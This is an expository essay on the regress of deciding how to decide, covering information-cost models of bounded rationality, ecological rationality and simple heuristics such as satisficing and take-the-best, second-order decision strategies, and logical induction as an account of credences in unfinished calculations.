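The social theorist Jon Elster accepted this conclusion in 1983. As Thorstad reports, Elster thought that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and act, and that she should do so by satisficing. Thorstad agrees that agents should stop somewhere, but he doesn't see how satisficing helps justify stopping. Acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. A satisficer also needs an aspiration level, an order in which to examine options and a way to adjust her aspirations, and she could deliberate about all of these.

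A better reason to stop is that the most she could gain from further thinking is worth less than the time it would take. Suppose the traveller is sure that no way of searching for hotels would beat her usual one by more than 5 dollars, and that comparing the alternatives would take time she values at 10 dollars. She can tell that she shouldn't compare them without knowing which is best. But she needs a basis for her confidence in the 5-dollar limit, and if she has to check it first, the regress continues.

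Often a designer, a learning process or natural selection fixes an agent's top-level procedure in advance, and the agent just runs it. On the kind of view Icard describes, an engineer may stipulate the utilities by which we judge an agent, or a biologist may use evolutionary fitness, and the agent need not represent either. A designer still has to stop her own deliberation somewhere, although she can spread the effort over every use of the procedure. Natural selection doesn't deliberate, so it faces no regress, but it isn't guaranteed to produce the best procedure. Lipman notes that evolutionary models also need assumptions about behaviour to start the process.

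Whatever fixed the top level explains why the agent stops there, but not whether it is a good place to stop. We can check that without solving a higher-level problem by sometimes making the agent think past its usual stopping point.

### Separate problems

Thorstad's own answer, level separation, is that the agent has several problems and does not need to combine them. Which room to book, how to search for one and how to choose a search method are all well-posed questions with their own options. The best response to some of them may be to do nothing. For example, twelfth-order deliberation would probably take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting.

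According to Thorstad, an agent faces a level of the regress only if it has options there that it can take as a rational agent. People may therefore face only the first few levels, though he leaves room for Bayesians who think we face them all. People also don't need to represent these problems in a complex way. On an increasingly popular view, they monitor their thinking largely through feelings it produces, such as a sense that an answer is wrong.

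Level separation is the most convincing answer to the worry that limited agents can't face an infinite hierarchy, and it also removes the need for a complete description. But it doesn't provide a method for meeting the standard it sets, and a well-posed problem can still be intractable. The question of which test the robot at the gap should run first is clear, but if there were hundreds of possible situations and tests, the robot might have no feasible way to answer it.

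### Building the limit into the choice

Ortega and colleagues try to avoid the second-level problem. They conclude that an agent can't fully account for its own resources, because the accounting uses some of them. Their agent tries to maximise *U* until something interrupts it, then acts on what it has found so far. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have deliberately traded off utility against the resources used in thinking.

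In one model, deliberation is a random search. The agent has a default distribution, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without thinking. It draws options from this distribution until it hits a target. If the target has probability *p* under the default, this takes 1/*p* draws on average.

Ortega and colleagues require the cost of a search to depend continuously on the target's probability *p*, to be higher for less likely targets and to add up over stages. For example, narrowing 64 equally likely options to 8 and then to 1 must have the same total cost as narrowing 64 to 1 directly. Because the probabilities of the stages multiply (1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64) while their costs add, only a cost proportional to −log *p* meets all three requirements. In bits, the cost is 3 for each stage and 6 for the whole search.

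When deliberation changes the default probabilities *p*₀ into new probabilities *p*, the corresponding cost is the relative entropy, the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) under the new probabilities. The agent then behaves as if it maximised

$$F(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first term is expected utility. The second is a penalty for departing from the default, which subtracts 1/β units of utility for each unit of information. A higher β therefore means a smaller penalty for the same amount of thinking.

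At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from option *b* to option *a* must make no difference. Per unit of probability, the move gains *U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*) and increases the charge by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}\right]$$

Setting the gain equal to the increase for every pair of options gives

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

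So the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its default probability times *e* to the power β*U*. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) gives a short proof that no other distribution does as well.

Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and the default is even.

| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Information used | Expected utility minus the charge |
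|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits | 0.62 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 bits | 0.86 |

At β = 0, the penalty on information is infinite and the agent follows its default. At β = 1, always choosing the better option would gain the agent 1 but incur a penalty of 0.69, leaving 0.31, which is less than the 0.50 it would get without thinking. It does best by choosing the better option only 73 per cent of the time.

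The agent can choose with these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an option from the default and accepts it with probability *e* to the power β(*U* − *U*\*), where *U*\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Ortega and colleagues prove that this produces exactly the right distribution. At β = 5 in the example, the agent always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one about once in 150 times, so it needs about two draws on average. It would still need about two if there were a million options, half worth 1 and half worth 0.

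### What fixes β and the default

Ortega and colleagues say their agent needs no higher-level optimisation, because its random search stops when resources run out. Whether this ends the regress depends on where β and the default come from.

The default has a large effect. If the better option has a default probability of 1 per cent instead of 50, an agent with β = 5 chooses it only 60 per cent of the time. If its default probability is zero, the agent never chooses it, however high β is.

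Bhandari notes that the default need not be arbitrary when the agent faces many different situations. The best default is then the agent's average behaviour, which is found as part of the solution. Suppose it rains on 90 per cent of days, and the agent earns 1 for taking an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and nothing otherwise. At β = 1, the agent should take the umbrella every day and never check the weather. At β = 5, its default should be to take the umbrella with probability 0.905, and the agent will then leave the umbrella at home on 94 per cent of dry days. But working out the best default requires knowing how often it rains and solving another optimisation problem.

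As for β, Bhandari shows that penalising an agent for using information is equivalent to limiting how much it can use. In the example with two options, a limit of 0.16 bits gives the same behaviour as β = 1. If the agent's hardware sets the limit, the agent doesn't have to choose β. But if the agent can choose to think for longer, it is in effect choosing β, and it has to decide how much effort to put into that choice.

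The sampling method also needs more than a limit on resources. The agent stops when it accepts an option, which may happen before or after its resources run out. If something interrupts it after five draws in the β = 5 example, there is a 3 per cent chance that it has accepted nothing, in which case it needs another rule. It also has to know *U*\*, the value of the best option. If it assumes this value is 2 when it is really 1, it needs about 300 draws instead of two.

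So this approach ends the regress only if something outside the agent's deliberation supplies β, the default and *U*\*. In that respect it is a version of the answer that a designer or evolution fixes the top level in advance, but it also describes precisely how such an agent will behave.

### Whether information measures computation

The information charge measures how far the agent's final choice departs from its default, which may have little to do with how much computation the choice took. If an agent must name one of ten digits and starts from a default that gives each digit equal probability, the charge is at most 3.3 bits. That limit is the same for the third digit of π and the trillionth, although the trillionth takes vastly more computation. Ortega and colleagues avoid this problem in their introductory example by assuming that the agent can evaluate any option in a fixed number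 of steps.

The measure is questionable even for pure search, because it grows with the logarithm of the expected number of draws. By this measure, a search that takes a million draws is only twice as demanding as one that takes a thousand, though it takes a thousand times as long if every draw takes the same time. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the exact relationship between their information measure and the usual measures of time and memory. The measure is more natural when the agent is limited mainly by how much information it can take in about its situation, like a shopper who can't keep track of every price.

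Ortega and colleagues also note that, for any behaviour, one can construct an objective that the behaviour maximises. The formula is therefore informative only if β and the default stay the same from one choice to the next. If β is fixed and the default is even, an agent that picks the better of two options 73 per cent of the time when their values differ by 1 should pick it 88 per cent of the time when they differ by 2.

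## Matching a heuristic to its environment

Most agents rely on heuristics instead of working out the value of a computation before they act. They do this because it saves effort, because they can't do the full calculation, or because the heuristic would give better answers even if they had unlimited computation.

Faster computers weaken the first two reasons, because calculations take less effort and more of them become feasible, but they don't affect the third. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that the third reason applies far more often than decision theorists assumed. Whether it applies depends on ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which the agent uses it. For example, a baseball player can catch a high ball by fixing his gaze on it and running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He can ignore the wind, the spin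 and the ball's speed. The rule works because of how balls fall, and Gigerenzer and Brighton note that it applies only once the ball is high in the air.

### Satisficing

A satisficer takes the first option that reaches her aspiration level, and the best level depends on what the environment offers. Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each costs 0.02 to inspect, and she can go back to earlier ones. If her best offer so far is *a*, the next one beats it with probability 1 − *a*, and then by (1 − *a*)/2 on average. She should stop when this expected gain no longer exceeds the cost *c* of looking:

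$$\frac{(1-a)^2}{2} = c, \quad\text{so}\quad a = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

With a cost of 0.02, the best aspiration level is 0.8. One offer in five reaches it, so she inspects five on average, which costs 0.10. The offer she accepts is worth 0.9 on average, leaving 0.8. (This is Simon's rule for selling a house, in which the acceptance price equals what the seller can expect from waiting.)

Setting the level slightly wrong does little harm here, though setting it too high is worse than setting it too low. She ends up with 0.78 on average at a level of 0.7, 0.75 at 0.9, and only 0.58 at 0.95.

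If offers never exceed 0.7, the same seller, with the same aspiration level of 0.8, never stops and pays 0.02 for every offer she rejects. Her best level in this environment would be about 0.53. She can protect herself by stopping after 20 offers and taking the best one. If offers do go up to 1, she will see 20 in a row below 0.8 only about 1 per cent of the time, so this precaution costs her less than 0.001 on average. If they never exceed 0.7, she ends up with about 0.27 instead of a loss that grows without limit.

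Satisficing also helps when an agent has several goals and no way to weigh them against each other. The traveller can require three stars and a maximum distance of five miles without deciding how many miles a star is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar practice in machine learning, where a designer may maximise a program's accuracy while setting acceptable levels for its running time and false alarm rate.

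### Tallying and take-the-best

Often an agent has to judge which of two options scores higher on something she can't observe, such as which of two cities has more people. She can use cues, which are features that tend to go with the answer. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it points to one option. Here is an invented example:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
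|---|---|---|---|
| Top-league football team | 90% | no | no |
| Intercity railway station | 80% | yes | no |
| University | 70% | no | yes |
| Regional capital | 60% | no | yes |

Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city and picks the city with more, tossing a coin if they tie. Here it picks City B, by two cues to one. Take-the-best goes through the cues in order of validity and picks the city favoured by the first cue that distinguishes them. The football cue doesn't, so take-the-best moves on to the station cue and picks City A without using the other two cues.

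If the cues are independent once we know which city is larger, and each city is equally likely to be larger at the outset, we can multiply the odds from each cue. The station favours A by 4 to 1. The university favours B by 7 to 3 and the capital favours B by 3 to 2, for combined odds of 3.5 to 1. City A is therefore slightly more likely to be larger, and take-the-best is right. If the station's validity were 75 per cent, its odds would be only 3 to 1, and tallying would be right.

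Take-the-best loses no accuracy by stopping early when each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Tallying loses no accuracy when the weights are equal.

Equal weights can work well even with only two cues. The psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. Dawes thought the main task was to choose the right cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

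### Why ignoring information can help

None of this yet explains how a heuristic could *beat* a method that uses all the information. The explanation comes from statistics. Suppose the agent wants to predict *y* = *f* + ε, where *f* is the part that the cues determine and ε is noise that averages 0. She learns a prediction *g* from a sample of past cases. Another sample would have led to another prediction, and ḡ is the average over all possible samples. Her error is then

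$$y - g = \varepsilon + (f - \bar{g}) + (\bar{g} - g)$$

Squaring this and averaging over samples and noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-g)^2\right] = \underbrace{(f-\bar{g})^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(g-\bar{g})^2\right]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^2\right]}_{\text{noise}}$$

The cross terms vanish because ε averages 0 whatever the sample, *g* − ḡ averages 0 by definition, and *f* − ḡ is the same for every sample. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions over every possible sample. Variance measures how much the prediction depends on the sample the agent got, and the noise is error she cannot reduce.

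Suppose the traveller wants to predict how the next guest will rate a hotel. The hotel's true average rating is 8 out of 10, and individual ratings have a variance of 4. If she averages *n* reviews, her prediction has no bias and a variance of 4/*n*. If she ignores the reviews and assumes that the hotel matches the city's average of 7, her prediction has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. With only two reviews, averaging them adds 2 to her expected squared error and ignoring them adds 1, so she predicts better without them. With 16 reviews, averaging adds only 0.25, so she should read them.

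Flexible methods tend to have low bias and high variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days, because the more complex curves had fitted the noise as well as the seasonal pattern.

Tallying estimates only the direction of each cue, not its weight. Take-the-best estimates an order for the cues but ignores how they depend on one another. A "greedy" version accounts for these dependencies by recalculating the validity of the remaining cues each time it adds one to the order. The greedy version fits known cases better, but Gigerenzer and Brighton report that ordinary take-the-best made more correct predictions in tests on real data.

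They also compared the two versions in artificial environments. In one, each cue outweighed all later cues combined and the cues were uncorrelated, which is the textbook case for take-the-best. The greedy version predicted better there, even though take-the-best had no bias. In another environment, with highly dependent cues, take-the-best predicted better. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both cases. So a heuristic that is unbiased in an environment isn't necessarily the better choice there. The choice also depends on how much data the agent has and how sensitive each method is to the sample.

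The formula applies to squared error, whereas most tests of take-the-best count right and wrong answers. Under that scoring, bias and variance don't simply add up, and variance can even help. Suppose an agent's estimate of the difference between two cities is on average one unit on the wrong side of zero. She is always wrong if her estimates don't vary, but she is right about 16 per cent of the time if they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit.

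### How heuristics do on real data

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran the best-known comparison in 1999, using 20 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and psychology. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They compared the heuristics with multiple linear regression, the standard statistical method, which estimates a separate weight for each cue. Each method learned from every pair in one half of the objects, then judged every pair in the other half. Take-the-best got 72 per cent right, tallying 69 per cent and regression 68 per cent. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two.

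However, the researchers had first turned every numerical cue into a yes-or-no cue by splitting it at the median. They did this to imitate people's imprecise knowledge, but it also removed information that regression could have used. When Czerlinski and her colleagues repeated the test with the exact numbers, take-the-best and regression tied at 76 per cent (Buckmann and Şimşek, 2017, *Decision Heuristics for Comparison*).

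Buckmann and Şimşek then ran a larger test with 56 data sets, exact numbers and stronger competing methods. The table shows the average share of correct answers for the two heuristics and two of these methods. A random forest combines many decision trees, and the elastic net is a form of linear regression that shrinks its weights towards zero to reduce variance.

| Training pairs | Data sets | Take-the-best | Tallying | Random forest regression | Elastic net |
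|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 68.9% | 69.4% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| 20 | 34 | 71.2% | 71.0% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| 50 | 19 | 73.9% | 72.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| 90 | 14 | 75.8% | 73.9% | 77.4% | 77.7% |

On average the heuristics were less accurate at every one of these sizes, even with only ten training examples. The gap was small, and on many individual data sets a heuristic did best over at least part of the range. Each heuristic took 0.4 seconds for one pass over the data, compared with about two minutes for a random forest and 283 minutes for the slowest method. A heuristic can be more accurate than plain regression, but the usual argument for choosing one over methods that control their own variance is that it saves nearly all of the computation and loses two to four percentage points of accuracy.

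Equal weights have done well in finance too. An investor who wants the best balance of risk and return among 25 assets has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. The 1/*N* rule, which splits the money equally, requires no estimates. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared it with 14 optimising models on seven data sets, and none was consistently better on new data. They calculated that with 25 assets, the standard model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat equal weights, and markets would presumably change by then.

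Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2017), in *Simple Regression Models*, used 60 data sets to test simple rules for predicting a number instead of choosing between two options. The four main rules were to weight every cue equally, use only the best cue, weight each cue by its correlation with the outcome, or weight cues by the rank of that correlation. With fewer than 15 training examples, equal weights and correlation ranks had lower average errors than both the elastic net and a random forest. When trained on 90 per cent of each data set, the sophisticated methods had average errors between 0.705 and 0.718, compared with 0.749 or more for the simple rules. Always predicting the average gave an error of 0.994.

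The averages hide large differences between data sets. Some simple rule had the lowest error at practically every training size in 22 of the 60 data sets, and at half of the sizes or more in another 21. But the best rule varied. Equal weighting was best throughout on six data sets and by far the worst over much of the range on four others. Using the single best cue gave the lowest error throughout on a set of school test results, but it was the worst or second-worst method throughout on 23 data sets.

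These counts overstate how well the simple rules perform, because they use the result of whichever of the four turned out best. An agent has to choose a rule before seeing the results. Lichtenberg and Şimşek recognise this and conclude that simple models allow good inferences "if one only knows which simple model to choose".

Choosing a model is hard even with enormous computing power. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used survey data on American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 facts about them and their families at age 15. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models and selected the one that did best on data held back for selection. On new data, the selected model explained a median of only 1 percentage point more of the variation than a regression on the single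 most predictive feature. For 31 per cent of outcomes it did worse than that regression, even though the regression was among the candidates. With data on about 2,000 families, the selection process often picked a model that had done well by chance.

Their most successful predictions illustrate Dawes's point about choosing cues. The best of the thousands of models explained 62 per cent of the variation in height at 15, against 33 per cent for the one-feature regression, which used the child's sex. The researchers then added one feature by hand, the child's height percentile at age nine, and the two-feature model also explained 62 per cent. (They did not test newer methods that come already trained on many other tables of data, which may do better.)

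### Thinking in advance

Take-the-best is quick to use because somebody has already ordered the cues. With 100 cities there are 4,950 pairs, and calculating a cue's validity from scratch means checking it on every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that counting only the cues looked up at the moment of choice omits this work. The objection is strongest for a one-off decision and matters little if the agent uses the same order thousands of times.

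In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) study how people and institutions avoid weighing up every case. They sort the strategies by when each requires effort, and they assume that a rational agent tries to minimise the combined burden of deciding and of making mistakes.

| Strategy | Effort beforehand | Effort at the moment of choice | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and presumptions | high | low | many similar decisions, or a need to plan |
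| Delegation | low | high, for the delegate | cases where someone trustworthy is better placed to decide |
| Small steps | low | low | unpredictable consequences |
| Picking | low | low | options that the agent can't rank |

Suppose a manager spends ten minutes judging each expense claim. Writing a rule would take her 20 hours, and applying it would take one minute per claim. The rule saves nine minutes a claim, so she recovers the 20 hours after about 133 claims. If the rule gets one claim in 20 wrong, and each mistake does as much harm as 40 lost minutes, the net saving falls to seven minutes a claim and she needs about 171 claims to recover the 20 hours.

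A presumption is a rule that special circumstances can override. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit distinguish it from a rule with listed exceptions, which someone can follow only if she knows whether an exception applies. A presumption lets her act until she learns of a reason to stop, so it is more useful when information is scarce.

Delegating a decision moves the effort to someone else, but the agent still has to find someone suitable and perhaps supervise them. It can also be unfair, for example if one parent leaves the other to deal alone with a child's drinking problem. An agent who puts off a decision in effect delegates it to her future self, who may know more.

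Picking means choosing without a reason, as shoppers do with breakfast cereal. People also pick when the stakes are very high and the options are too different to compare.

One heuristic is to take small steps, as a couple do when they live together before deciding whether to marry, or as a judge does when she settles only the case in front of her. In support of small steps, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit cite experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which people tried to improve life in a simulated region by drilling wells or improving the care of cattle. Most eventually caused a disaster because they overlooked side effects. The few who succeeded made small, reversible changes and watched what happened. But small steps can add up to harm when each looks fine separately, as a smoker's next cigarette does. A rule works better in such cases because it settles all the choices at once.

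### Choosing from the toolbox

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of specialised heuristics. An agent with several heuristics must make a second-order decision about which one to use.

She could keep track of how often each heuristic succeeds. This works well if she faces the same kind of problem many times and finds out whether she was right. Suppose one heuristic is right 70 per cent of the time and another 65 per cent. If she tries each on 20 separate cases and keeps the one with the better record, she will keep the worse one about 37 per cent of the time. With 1,000 cases each, the risk falls to about 1 per cent. Each heuristic she adds is another chance for a poor one to do well by luck, as happened with Cantrell and colleagues' thousands of models. The toolbox therefore has its own trade-off between bias and variance. With too few heuristics, none may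 fit, and with too many, she can't tell which one does. Lichtenberg and Şimşek suggest a program that chooses among a few very different simple models, but they leave open whether it could choose well from a small number of examples.

An agent could also choose a heuristic by looking at features of the situation. In early work that Gigerenzer and Brighton summarise, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found that tallying did well against regression when the cues explained at most half of the variation in the outcome, there were no more than ten objects per cue, and the cues were correlated. An agent can count her cues and past cases, but she may have to guess how predictable the outcome is. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think that the salient features of a situation usually suggest a strategy without much deliberation. They add that working out the best strategy on the spot could be as burdensome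 as the decision it was meant to simplify.

Trying every cue order soon becomes infeasible, since ten cues have about 3.6 million possible orders and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the order that gets the most known cases right is NP-hard. Take-the-best instead sorts the cues by validity, which is quick. This may lose little accuracy, since the order that best fits the known cases is not necessarily the one that best predicts new ones.

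Individuals get many of their heuristics from evolution or from other people. Evolution presumably gave the peahen her rule of inspecting three or four males and choosing the one with the most eyespots. People copy the methods of successful neighbours, which spares them trial and error, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that copying also spreads bad practices. An inherited heuristic may also have suited an environment that no longer exists, and the agent may not know what that environment was.

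### Rejecting optimisation or moving it up a level

Gigerenzer and Brighton say their findings challenge the classical view that rational decisions weigh and add up all the information. Many economists see no challenge to that view. Kenneth Arrow, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes boundedly rational procedures as "fully optimal procedures when one takes account of the cost of computation". On this view, an agent who uses take-the-best is still optimising, but under constraints.

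Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the amount of computation a method uses is often irrelevant, because a heuristic may predict better even when computation is unlimited. This is a good objection to Arrow's wording, but it doesn't show that optimisation is the wrong standard for procedures. Bounded optimality ranks programs by what they achieve. If take-the-best achieves more than any other program the agent could run, it is bounded-optimal, whether it does so by saving time or by reducing variance.

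Ignoring information is also probably never ideal. Parpart, Jones and Love show in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian inference by an agent with infinitely strong prior beliefs about the cues' weights. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no such beliefs. In all their simulations, some model between these extremes did better than both.

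The hotel example shows why. Suppose hotels typically differ from the city's average by about one point. The traveller then does best to give the average of *n* reviews a weight of *n*/(*n* + 4) and the city's average the rest. With two reviews, this adds 0.67 to her expected squared error, compared with 1 for ignoring them and 2 for relying on them entirely. With 16 reviews it adds 0.20, which is again less than either alternative. Extra reviews therefore do no harm if she discounts them correctly, but to do so she needs to know how much hotels vary and how much guests disagree. If she has to estimate both from a handful of hotels, the estimates add variance, and a cruder rule may do better.

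Research on ecological rationality needs a standard for judging heuristics, which in practice is usually predictive accuracy, but it doesn't need anyone to find the best procedure. The agent who uses the heuristic need not compare anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy overstates the case when it argues that the research programme is itself committed to optimisation because it specifies heuristics as algorithms and ranks them by performance. A researcher who finds that take-the-best beats tallying in some environment has compared two procedures by a common standard. To optimise, she would need the full set of procedures the agent could use and a probability for each environment the agent might face.

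The disagreement matters in practice when an agent can't put probabilities on environments. Suppose the seller knows that offers go up to either 1 or 0.7 but has no idea which. An optimiser has to assign credences. If she gives each possibility 50 per cent, her best fixed aspiration level is about 0.57, and if she is 90 per cent confident that offers go up to 1, it is about 0.64. A seller who refuses to assign credences could choose 0.6 because it comes within 0.05 of the best result in both environments. The two approaches lead to nearly the same behaviour here. But if offers might also go up to only 0.5, a level of 0.6 could keep her searching forever, and the rule of giving up after 20 offers matters more than the exact level.

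## Assigning probabilities to unfinished calculations

Someone who bets on a remote digit of π is uncertain only because she hasn't finished the calculation. The digit already follows from what she knows, so she has no new evidence to wait for, unlike a seller who can learn how high offers go by watching them come in.

### Savage's bet

Suppose a ticket costs €1 and pays €8 if a certain remote digit is a 7. If the bettor's credence in a 7 is one tenth, the ticket's expected payout is 80 cents, so buying it without computing the digit loses 20 cents on average. She could instead compute the digit first and buy only if it is a 7, which gains €7 one time in ten, or 70 cents on average. She should do this if computing the digit costs less than 70 cents, and otherwise decline the bet. If the prize were €12, buying without computing would gain 20 cents on average and computing first would gain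 €1.10 before costs, so computing would be worth up to 90 cents.

This is the ordinary value-of-computation formula, but the credence of one tenth is incoherent. Coherence requires a credence of 1 or 0, and a real person can reliably meet that requirement only by computing the digit. If computing it costs €3 and the prize is €8, she loses €2.30 on average by doing so.

An agent who assigns probability one tenth to each possible value of a digit she hasn't calculated is incoherent, even though her probabilities add up to 1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A conclusion must be at least as probable as what implies it, so to be coherent she must be as sure of the 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Mathematicians were in the same position with Fermat's last theorem until Andrew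 Wiles completed a proof in 1994, whereas a coherent agent who accepted the axioms would have been certain of it all along.

By the Dutch book argument, she is irrational too. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 7 can pay her 10 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if the digit is 7, so she is certain to lose 90 cents. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strong, since the bookie only needs to know one logical fact that she doesn't.

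The paradox that Savage suspected may be the regress of deciding how to decide, or it may come from an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below one half. If the agent's credence is below one half, the sentence is true and the agent should raise its credence. Otherwise the sentence is false and the agent should lower its credence.

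### Relaxing the requirement

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in 1967. He thought the problem affected everything that follows from an agent's beliefs, not just bets on mathematics. He proposed weakening the requirement so that a conclusion must be at least as probable as its premises only once the agent has worked out that it follows from them. The bettor may then give some credence to the even digits until she has established that the digit is odd, after which she must give them none.

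Good had seen the problem by 1950. He allowed credences to change through thought alone, and called such credences dynamic probabilities. For example, a chess player may become less confident of winning after looking two moves further ahead.

He also had a way to keep such credences coherent, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The bettor imagines an accomplice who knows the digit but doesn't tell her enough to work it out. She can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. The encyclopedia calls this a trick that changes the subject of her uncertainty. It fails if she is certain that the accomplice would announce the true digit, because coherence then again requires her credence in "he will announce a 7" to be 1 or 0. The trick works only if her model leaves out the arithmetic that connects the announcement to π. In practice, it is often sensible to model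 a calculation this way, as a sealed box that prints digits.

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a more direct way to restrict what an agent has to consider. An event is epistemically possible if it is consistent with her information, and only one digit is. An event is apparently possible if she has not yet found it inconsistent with her information, so all ten digits are apparently possible until she does some computing. Reasoning with undetected contradictions does not always produce nonsense. Rohit Parikh showed in 1971 that some inconsistent theories of arithmetic are harmless in practice, because every derivation of a contradiction is too long to write out.

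These proposals all permit a credence of one tenth but don't require it. A bettor who gives the 7 a credence of 0.9 for no reason breaks no rule, because the bettor has not yet found any inconsistency. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about relaxing the requirement until an implication is proved, since doing so leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

### Credences as prices

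*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, calls it a "partial solution" to the problem. Logical induction keeps the idea behind the Dutch book but limits the bookie's computation.

Every day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 dollar for each sentence of a formal language. If it prices "this digit is a 7" at 10 cents, anyone may buy or sell a share at that price, and the share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, and by day *n* it might have listed everything that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to get its prices right well before the process finds the proofs.

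A trader is a program that produces, for each day, a strategy setting how many shares to buy or sell at given prices. It must do this efficiently, meaning that its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For example, a trader limited to *n*³ steps gets a million steps on day 100.

To judge a trader, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every "world" that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. A world here is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if the set of values

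$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ not ruled out by day } n \right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit, where *T* with subscript *i* is the trade on day *i*. In words, there is a fixed amount that the trader never appears to have lost more than, and its apparent gains grow beyond any bound. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader exploits.

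Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have been down is \$4.50, on day 9. By day 1,000 it is up \$500 and still gaining 50 cents a day, so this reasoner isn't a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and shares of A and B are priced at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost \$5. Once someone proves "A or B", the twenty shares together are worth at least \$10 in every remaining world.

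Knowing one digit of π is no longer enough for the bookie to exploit the reasoner. A trader may have the digit built in, but it can profit only until the reasoner's price adjusts, so its total gain is limited. To gain without limit, a trader needs a pattern that keeps producing profitable trades.

### Finding the prices

The reasoner has to withstand infinitely many traders at once, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this. It lists all the efficient traders and lets one more start trading each day. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that might exceed it. Then it combines all the trades into those of a single trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.

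The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Suppose that at a price of *p*, one group of traders orders 3 × (0.9 − *p*) shares of a sentence and another orders 0.1 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. Their orders cancel at *p* = 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.1 with weights 3 and 1. If the traders still buy at a price of 1, they can't gain, because no share is ever worth more than a dollar. The algorithm keeps the possible gain on day *n* below 2^(−*n*) dollars, so the combined trader never gains more than a dollar in total.

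This works only because strategies must respond continuously to prices. With the sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above would place orders at every price. A trader that responds continuously shifts gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. Because no trader can react to arbitrarily small differences in price, the reasoner can price the paradoxical sentence close to 50 cents without anyone making a fortune.

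### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties from this one criterion, mostly by showing that if a property failed, some trader could profit from the failure forever.

For example, each price must converge. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle and never holding more than one share. In the limit, the prices are also coherent.

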